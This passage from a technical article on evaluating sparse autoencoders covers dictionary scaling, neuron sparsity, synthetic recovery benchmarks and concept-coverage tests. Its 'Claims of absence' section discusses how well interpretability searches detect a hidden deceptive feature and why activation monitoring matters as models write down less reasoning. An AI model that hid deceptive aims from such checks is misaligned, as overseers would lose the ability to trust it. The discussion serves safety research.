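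Small and large dictionaries also reconstruct mostly the same tokens badly, so a safety team can't assume that a larger dictionary will fix the texts on which its current one does worst. Choosing better latent values for each token, without retraining, reduced the nonlinear error very slightly. Predicting the error from autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more.

None of these percentages gives the number of missing features. Suppose that about 100 perpendicular features of equal size are active on each token. A missing feature of the same size that is active on one token in a million contributes about one hundred-millionth of the variance. The 3.3% of the variance that is still shrinking at a million latents could come from more than three million such features, or from a handful of common ones.

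*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives another reason for caution about the shrinking part. It considers features that vary along a curve or surface, as the days of the week might lie around a circle. An autoencoder can represent the circle with a few latents, each covering one arc, and then reduce its error by using more latents that cover shorter arcs.

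If one latent is active at each point on a circle of radius 1, the unexplained share of the circle falls from about 18% with four latents to 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. If every token lies on the circle, the ninth latent lowers the average squared error by about 0.010 and the 24th by about 0.0005. A latent for a new feature of length 1 that is active on one token in 1,000 would lower it by 0.001. Training would therefore favor dividing the circle into finer arcs over adding the new feature until the circle had about 19 latents, and the error would keep falling until then without any new features being found. It is uncertain whether large dictionaries often do this, but the drop in error as a dictionary grows is not a reliable measure of how many new features it contains.

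### How many neurons a model needs

The neurons of an MLP layer are a complete set in the sense of reconstruction, because together they determine the layer's output exactly. How many of them a model needs at once is an open question.

The removal experiment by Tigges and colleagues in November 2026, which raised the loss by 2.9%, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did not touch the shared expert, which processes every token.

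Different neurons survive on each token, so the result doesn't mean the model could do without 92% of its neurons. The rise of 2.9% may also be larger than it sounds. On the illustrative scaling curve above, an increase from 2.0 to 2.058 would be like losing about two thirds of the training compute, though the true figure for this model could be quite different.

The follow-up by inneratom-ai later that month measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each of the four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token.

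| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The share is the right figure for comparing how sparse two models are. For someone explaining what a model did on one token, the number of neurons in that share matters more, and 286,000 is far too many to read by hand.

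The result also depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. With the shared expert included, the rule used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18% of the active neurons in the model they tested. If all active neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer, keeping 12% is enough for the same loss. inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but had not yet checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

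### Claims of absence

Completeness matters most when researchers report that they did not find something. A report that no deceptive feature was found is reassuring only if the search would probably have found such a feature if one existed. Completeness matters less for the claim that a particular feature represents deception, which can be true even if many other features are missing from the dictionary.

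Suppose a team searches for a deceptive feature by running a model on test prompts and reading the descriptions of all the active latents. Suppose also that, if the model has such a feature, there is a 90% chance that the dictionary contains a latent for it, a 70% chance that this latent activates on the test prompts, and an 80% chance that a reader recognizes it from its description. The search would then find the feature about half of the time ($0.9\times0.7\times0.8\approx0.50$). A team that initially thought there was a 10% chance of such a feature should still think the chance is about 5% after finding nothing.

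Nobody knows the 90% figure for a real model, and it can't be worked out from explained variance. A deceptive feature might be rare, and would then contribute almost nothing to the variance or the average loss. The figure for the test prompts is also a problem, because an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about novel and unexpected behavior. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to the November neuron results by recalling that such behavior was largely why safety researchers turned to interpretability. A feature that stayed inactive on 10,000 random prompts could still be active on up to about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind, or 300,000 in a billion.

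Working with neurons avoids the problem of a missing latent because the list of neurons is known, but a person still has to understand them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 2–4% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) are not yet understood, though the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts. Out of 100,000 poles, an unwanted mechanism could go unnoticed in 2,000 to 4,000. A mechanism could also be spread over many neurons that each look harmless.

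Even a set containing every true feature would not fully explain the model's computation. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that features have to communicate through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features, so some pairs of features have large connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. A researcher who treated these connections as part of the mechanism would attribute roles to the features that they don't have.

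A claim of absence is easier to defend if the team states what it searched and how well the search works. The team might report that no latent active on 10,000 specified prompts had a description related to deception, that the reconstruction error on those prompts was no larger than usual, and that a classifier trained on known deceptive examples found no sign of deception in the error. The team could also train a model to deceive and report how often the same search detects the deception, though deception that is trained deliberately may be easier to find than deception that arises on its own.

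Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking a complete account of a model. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

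Lindsey sees a growing need for monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, does this much better than earlier Claude models. As models write down less of their reasoning, claims that they have no hidden aims will depend more on evidence from their activations.

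Some researchers still think that full understanding is worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress toward simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce a model's behavior, and argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. These are good reasons to continue the research, but nobody has yet achieved completeness, so safety decisions about current models can't rely on it.

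## Recovery tests where the true features are known

Researchers can count how many true features a dictionary has found only in artificial data, where they planted the features themselves.

### Building a test

A recovery test has five steps:

1. Choose $N$ feature directions $\mathbf{f}_i$, each of length 1, in a space with $D$ dimensions. $N$ is usually larger than $D$, so the directions have to overlap.
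2. Decide how often each feature is active and how strongly.
3. For each sample, draw the active features at random and add them up to make an artificial activation.
4. Train an SAE on these activations. It never sees the directions or which features were active.
5. Compare the latents with the planted features.

The activation in step 3 is

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

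where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength.

Many tests of this kind are small. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 equally common features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active in each sample. The features of a real model are presumably far more numerous, very unequal in frequency, and related to one another.

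### Measures of recovery

The simplest measure takes each true feature and finds the latent whose direction is closest to it. If $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1, the best match for feature $i$ is

$$m_i = \max_j\; \mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

which is a cosine similarity. Researchers report the average of $m_i$ over all true features, or the share of features for which it exceeds a cutoff such as 0.8. The average needs care because it is well above zero even for a useless dictionary. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given feature.

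The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to count for only one true feature. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\mathcal{M}$ with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs. With $L$ latents,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} |\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j|$$

Uniqueness is instead computed by matching each latent to its best true feature, then dividing the number of different features matched by the number of latents.

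These three measures compare only directions. To test whether latents are active at the right times, researchers treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching true feature, compute its F1 score over many samples, and average the scores across latents. Precision and recall here describe how well a latent detects that feature, so a latent that is active too often has low precision.

Suppose there are four true features, A, B, C and D. The directions of C and D have a cosine of 0.6, and all other pairs are perpendicular. A dictionary has four latents, two pointing along A, one along B and one along C. The latents for A and B are active exactly when their feature is. The latent for C is active whenever C is, but also whenever D is, because the two directions overlap. C and D are equally common and never occur together, so as a detector of C this latent has a precision of 0.5, a recall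 of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for each latent, averaged | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 | 1.00 |
| F1 of activity, averaged | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67)/4 | 0.92 |
| Best match for each true feature, averaged | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 | 0.90 |
| MCC | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 | 0.75 |
| Uniqueness | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| True features with a match above 0.8 | 3/4 | 75% |

Three of the averages are at least 0.90 even though the dictionary has no latent for D. The average best match per true feature is high because the latent for C counts as the match for both C and D. One-to-one matching leaves only the spare latent for A to pair with D, and that latent is perpendicular to D.

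MCC can also fail to show that a feature is missing. If we delete the spare latent, the dictionary has three latents for four features, so the formula divides by three and MCC rises to 1. Uniqueness also rises to 1, although D is still missing. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features, a perfect MCC means only that every latent matches a true feature. The share of true features with a close match is the only measure in the table that directly measures the dictionary's completeness.

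### Good reconstruction with little recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave the autoencoders favorable settings, with 3,200 latents to match the number of directions and a target of 20 active latents per sample to match the average number of active features.

The comparison covered four sparse autoencoder designs that differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on every sample. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so some samples can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero. The fourth design was a Matryoshka autoencoder.

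When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, for example, only three of the 3,200 features had a matching latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs must have failed because of how they learn.

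Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal, as they seem to be in real models. The most common features were active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, or fewer than 300 of the 3,200. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

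Training neglects the rarer features because they account for so little of the activity. The feature frequencies imply that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity and the rarer half for less than 1%, so ignoring the rarer half barely worsens a dictionary's reconstruction.

Explained variance can be high even when the latents match none of the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector accounts for about 12% of its squared length (0.35²). If each further latent removed the same share of what was left, 20 latents would leave about 8% unexplained. An ordinary SAE selects latents less effectively than this, but a dictionary that contains no true features could clearly still explain 67% of the variance.

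The recovery figures are a poor guide to real models, partly because the tests used only 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension to match the size of real dictionaries, but the overlap between neighboring features depends mainly on the number of dimensions and only weakly on the number of features. With 32 random features per dimension in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a feature and its nearest neighbor would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, compared with 0.35 in 100 dimensions.

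This crowding makes it hard to tell which features are active, even when their directions are known. If 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, their overlaps add noise of about 0.45 to the reading along any other feature's direction. About 40 inactive features would have readings above 1, as would about ten of the 20 active ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and the features in their test are independent. Correlation may well make recovery harder, but more dimensions would make it easier.

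### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with more of the structure that researchers expect in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active in each sample. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap by a similar amount in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

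About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 hierarchies. Each starts with one general feature, with four more specific ones below it, and so on for three levels. A specific feature can be active only when the one above it is, and at most one of the four can be active at a time. For example, an animal feature might have "dog" and "bird" below it. The researchers also added weak correlations between features and made some features much more common than others.

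They recommend training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features. Even a perfect dictionary of this size would recover just 25% of the features. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how cleanly a dictionary learns the more common features, and provides little evidence about whether it would find the rare ones.

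Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page gives these results for dictionaries with an average of 25 active latents. The standard design uses a sparsity penalty. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained.

| Design | F1 of activity | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.999 | 0.78 |
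| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction and the worst F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its F1 and MCC fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. Choosing a dictionary for a real model by explained variance could therefore favor the worse one.

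Accurate detection is possible despite the crowding in this test. Linear classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So the activations contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features, and the dictionaries in the table did not use all of it.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and again TopK did best. With 20 active latents, its average best match was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Matryoshka came last, although it leads the table above. The two teams used different measures and training settings, so neither ranking is good evidence that one design is better in general. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to the simplified data, because when they compared the designs with partly random baselines on a real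 model, TopK did no better than the others.

### How many latents should be active

Using more latents per sample raises the detectors' recall and lowers their precision, as with the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active in an average SynthSAEBench sample. Suppose each common feature has its own latent. If 20 latents are active and all are correct, precision is 1 and recall is 0.80, for an F1 of 0.89. If 45 are active, including the correct 25, recall is 1 but precision is 0.56, and F1 falls to 0.71.

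BatchTopK's F1 is 0.82 with 20 active latents and 0.73 with 25, while its MCC stays at about 0.75. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) likewise found that as the number of active latents rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily for four of five designs, while MCC rose slightly or leveled off. MCC doesn't penalize a latent for being active too often, because it compares only directions.

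Someone training a dictionary on a real model doesn't know how many true features are active on each token, so they have to choose the number of active latents without knowing the best trade-off. Explained variance won't help them find it, because it usually keeps improving as more latents become active.

### Raising the score

No design in the original experiments came close to the classifiers' F1 of 0.97, but an AI agent matched it within days. In a follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes giving Claude the benchmark and leaving it to propose, code and test improvements. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and later to 0.97, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change adapted a 2010 method that uses the reconstruction error to correct the first estimate of the latents' values. A reader replied that their agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 with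 a different method, which switches off latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

MCC is harder to raise. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the features' true activity, so every latent was active exactly when it should be, but MCC still reached only about 0.87. The likely reason is feature hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small mixes correlated features. A dictionary can therefore detect features almost perfectly while its directions remain somewhat wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to steer a model with them.

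These gains have not clearly carried over to language models. The correction method failed on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and at weaker settings Chanin could not distinguish any improvement from noise. Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to this synthetic model and plans to test them on a varied set of models. Until such tests succeed, a high SynthSAEBench score is weak evidence that a method will find a real model's features.

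### Known answers for descriptions

Researchers can test automated descriptions in the same way, by asking an explainer to describe something whose behavior they already know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions for this purpose. The explainer can run a function on inputs but can't see its code.

The functions include arithmetic, string operations, and factual relations such as a country's capital. The 140 functions most like neurons each respond to one concept, such as "road transport" or "plants and botany". To compute each function's value for a word, the researchers asked a language model, Vicuna-13B, whether the word is associated with the concept and used the model's probability of answering yes. The value averaged 0.85 on words that people had listed for the concept and 0.08 on words from other concepts. Another 60 functions respond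 to either of two unrelated concepts, like a polysemantic neuron.

For arithmetic and string functions, the explainer writes code, and the researchers compare the code's output with the true function's. For written descriptions, a judge picks which of three examples best matches the description. Only one example comes from the right function, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed an exception, which made its description too broad. For example, a function might give the capital of every country except those in one region.

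Scores depended heavily on the choice of test. On string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 when its code had to reproduce the outputs exactly and 0.82 when the judge chose among three examples. The wrong examples came from randomly chosen functions of the same type, which made them easy negatives that the judge could often reject using even a vague description.

On functions that respond to a concept, the starting point also mattered.

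| What GPT-4 could use | Concepts | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| A fixed set of examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Without examples, the agent tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to arachnids. Giving it a few relevant examples solved this, and an explainer for a real feature usually starts with such examples.

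GPT-4's scores are mainly of historical interest, since far more capable agents describe neurons today. The design is still useful because it can show that a description is wrong without using another description as the standard. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses 80 synthetic features to apply a similar idea to activation strength.

More recently, researchers have also looked for ways to test explainers on real models, where the correct explanations are unknown. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's agreement with expert-written explanations can hide deeper problems with the evaluation. It proposes an initial test that checks whether parts of the model are functionally interchangeable, which requires no expert explanations.

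### What artificial data can establish

The main objection to synthetic recovery tests is that they assume every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. The experimenter builds the data that way, but a real model may represent some things along curves or surfaces, or in a form nobody has thought of. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how much hierarchy a realistic test should have.

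The SynthSAEBench paper argues that the benchmark sets a minimum standard. Sparse autoencoders are designed for exactly this kind of data, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. The paper also notes that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in real models. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct less well but do well on other tests, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do worse on those tests, and classifiers trained on labels beat both.

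The reply works only if the synthetic case is easier than a real model. Korznikov and colleagues' test uses 100 dimensions, which makes it harder in at least one important way, so a design that fails it might still do well on a real model. SynthSAEBench is a fairer minimum standard because the classifiers detect its common features easily. The resemblance to real models is encouraging, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation because these were known to cause trouble for SAEs, so some of the resemblance was expected.

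How realistic a test must be depends on the claim being tested. The claim that high explained variance proves a dictionary has found the true features is general, so one counterexample refutes it, even an artificial one. Korznikov and colleagues provide several. Estimating what share of a real model's features a dictionary has found would require data that closely resemble the model, and no existing test justifies applying the 7–9% figure, or any other, to a language model.

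Some benchmarks avoid artificial activations by using a working network with a known mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to build one. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train an ordinary network so that its internal steps match a mechanism they chose in advance. These networks produce their own activations, so researchers don't have to assume how features combine. However, the programs are much simpler than anything a language model does, and a mechanism researchers impose may differ from one a model would learn by itself.

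## Coverage of known concepts in real models

The true features of a real language model are unknown, but researchers can list concepts that the model probably represents and check which of them have a feature in the dictionary. For example, if a model can name every chemical element, we might expect a complete dictionary to include a feature for each one.

The researcher lists concepts in advance, labels inputs for each one, and tests every latent as a detector of each concept. A concept counts as covered if some latent detects it well enough, for instance with an F1 above 0.5. Precision and recall in this section measure how well the latents detect concepts, not how accurate the latents' descriptions are.

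### London boroughs and chemical elements

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt that ended in a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. The model wrote descriptions of these latents, and a person judged whether any description specifically named the concept. For Feynman, "Mid-20th century physicists" did not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" was just barely enough.

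Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name many streets in them. But researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

Whether a concept had a feature depended heavily on how often people write about it. Templeton and colleagues tested 100–200 each of elements, cities, animals and foods, choosing names with few other common meanings. A dictionary had a 50% chance of having a feature for a concept whose frequency was slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of latents that aren't dead. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, finding a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

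Some of the extra latents in larger dictionaries come from feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. By contrast, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The 60% figure therefore measures the share of boroughs that have their own feature, not how much the dictionary preserves about boroughs.

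The test can also give the wrong result. A latent could pass by activating on a single prompt, even if it missed most other mentions of the borough. A good latent could fail because it had only the sixth-highest activation or because its automated description was poor. Later tests avoid both problems by measuring each latent's activity on many labeled inputs.

### Chess and Othello

In a board game, a computer can work out the correct labels from the moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Both models received only lists of moves, but linear probes can read the position of each piece from their activations, which shows that they track the board internally.

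The main list for chess contained 768 properties, one for each combination of 12 piece types and 64 squares, such as a white knight on f3. The list for Othello contained 128. The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them in two ways.

Their coverage score takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(i,t;g)$$

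Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of properties, $i$ is a latent, and $t$ is the activity threshold, as a fraction of the latent's highest activation. Coverage is an average of the best matches, so a coverage of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the properties have a feature.

The board reconstruction score allows several latents to represent the same property. On 1,000 training games, the researchers found every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any latent found for it was active, then computed the F1 of the whole predicted board.

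| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best dictionary for the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many latents respond to a particular arrangement of pieces. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 40 of 100 positions, and each of four latents is active on a different ten of those 40. Each latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, so coverage for this property is 0.40. Together the four latents identify all 40 positions, so they reconstruct the property perfectly. The dictionary is therefore good for reading the board but poor for finding a single knight feature.

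The linear probes show that the missing information is in the models' activations, so the dictionaries are responsible for most of the gap. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on both scores than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked about equal on the usual measures, loss recovered and sparsity.

The wording of the list of concepts can change the result even when the labels are perfect. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually represent "my knight" or "my king" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than "the white knight", so they used only activations from just before White's turn. If they had included activations from both players' turns, a list worded in terms of White and Black would have made the latents look much less reliable.

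### Protein features

In biology, experts have already labeled long lists of concepts. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained dictionaries on ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model that reads a protein as a sequence of amino acids. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. The concepts include binding sites and domains, which are stretches of a protein with a particular structure or function.

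A latent counted as matching a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on both a validation set and a held-out set, which guards against chance matches among about 10,000 latents. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons per layer matched a concept, covering 15 concepts. Dictionaries for a version of the model with shuffled weights matched no concepts, although they had hundreds of latents for individual amino acids.

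Many latents respond to only a small part of a labeled region. One is active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall across the amino acids in these domains is only 1.1%, so its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the latent is active at any position in it. The latent's recall and F1 are then both 1. This measure is suitable for testing whether the latent detects the presence of the domain, but not whether it marks where the domain begins and ends.

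The 0.5 cutoff is also lenient. Three latents matched a kind of barrel-shaped structure found in TonB-dependent receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to these receptors. The other two passed the cutoff even though they respond to similar barrels in many proteins.

A concept may have no feature because the model never learned it. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared dictionaries of 20,480 latents each for ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The dictionaries for the larger model covered 233 of 476 concepts (48.9%). Those for the smaller model covered 72 or 95 (15.1% or 20.0%), depending on the type of autoencoder. Someone who tested only the smaller model might have blamed the autoencoder for missing concepts that the model itself represented poorly or not at all.

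A supervised probe can help distinguish these explanations. If a probe detects the concept in the model's activations, as in the chess and Othello models, the information is there but the dictionary has no single latent for it. If a well-trained probe fails too, the model may lack the concept or represent it in a form the probe can't detect.

### Sparse probing

A dictionary may represent a concept with a few latents instead of one. Sparse probing measures how few are enough to identify the concept. For a concept such as "this text is in French", the researcher finds the $k$ latents most informative about the labels, trains a logistic regression on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new text. High accuracy at a small $k$ means a few latents capture the concept.

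Chanin gives results for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents on sae-probes, a set of 113 classification tasks. Average accuracy was 76.3% with one latent, 78.0% with two and 80.0% with five. The fifth latent adds less than the first, but a detector with 80% accuracy is not reliable enough for most purposes.

Ordinary probes usually detect known concepts better than SAE latents do. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression on the model's activations, including when labels were scarce or noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. An SAE is therefore probably the wrong tool for someone who already has labels for a concept and only wants to detect it.

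A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the concept, because the probe can detect information that later parts of the network don't use.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether changing a feature changes the model's answer about one fact without changing its answers about others. The benchmark covers five types of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with at least four attributes. The attributes for cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

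The test uses interchange. For a proposed feature for a city's continent, the researcher takes the feature's value on "Tokyo is a large city" and inserts it while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same edit on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The final score is their average:

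$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An edit that does nothing would score 0% for cause and, if the model's original answers are all correct, 100% for isolation, averaging 50%. An edit that replaced every fact about Paris with the corresponding fact about Tokyo could also average 50%, with 100% for cause and 0% for isolation. An average near 50% is therefore hard to interpret without the separate scores.

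The researchers compared several methods on the language model Llama 2 7B. They tested each method on entities that were not in its training data and, separately, on new prompts.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Supervised probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Best supervised method | 60.1% | 65.6% |

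The best method had an advantage because it was trained directly to change the target attribute while preserving the others. The autoencoder's edits replaced the model's activations with a reconstruction, so some of the damage may come from reconstruction error rather than the choice of latents. The result is still good evidence that finding latents that predict an attribute isn't enough to control it without affecting other attributes.

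Some attributes may not be separate in the model. Huang and colleagues found it hard to separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of their five supervised methods, but they could separate language from continent. A dictionary with no feature for a city's language independent of its country may therefore describe the model correctly.

### Supervised dictionaries

A low score on a task is hard to interpret unless we know how well any dictionary could do. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) builds a dictionary from labels to use as a standard for comparison.

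One evaluation used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that do this. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of the two comes first.

The supervised feature for one value $v$ of an attribute is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

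$$\mathbf{u}_v = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x}\mid v) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x})$$

Adding the three features for a sentence to the overall average gives an approximation of its activation. To change Mary to Anna, the researcher subtracts the feature for Mary and adds the one for Anna:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Anna}}$$

Makelov and colleagues tested whether dictionaries' reconstructions are sufficient and necessary for the task, whether changing a few features has the intended effect (control), and whether the features have interpretations that fit their effects. For each sentence, the control test searches for the few latents whose removal or addition brings the activation closest to that of the desired sentence, so an autoencoder doesn't have to use the same three attributes.

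Edits using the supervised features agreed with the ideal edit more than 80% of the time, leaving aside edits to the repeated name, where making no edit often gave the right answer. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did worse but were still useful. Those trained on general web text did even worse, and often needed changes to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. They gave about as much control as task-trained autoencoders whose directions were kept random throughout training.

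This result changed as autoencoders improved. In a June 2024 follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences came close to the supervised features, and TopK autoencoders did best in most cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) also reports that TopK autoencoders almost match supervised features in the quality of their edits. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) call the newer designs competitive with supervised features. The early failure was therefore partly due to the autoencoders of the time. However, the task is very narrow, so a dictionary trained on its sentences has far fewer concepts to learn than one trained on general text.

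The study also found that autoencoders can miss even a common concept that is important to the model when a slightly stronger concept is present in the same activations. One part of the model represents both names, and removing either has about the same effect on the answer. The autoencoders reliably learned features for the name that appears once but few for the repeated name, whose features were slightly smaller. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the larger features in the activations, the autoencoders found more of the smaller ones.

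### Auditing SAEBench

Besides its test of absorption, SAEBench includes sparse probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability. It also has two scores based on removing latents from a classifier.

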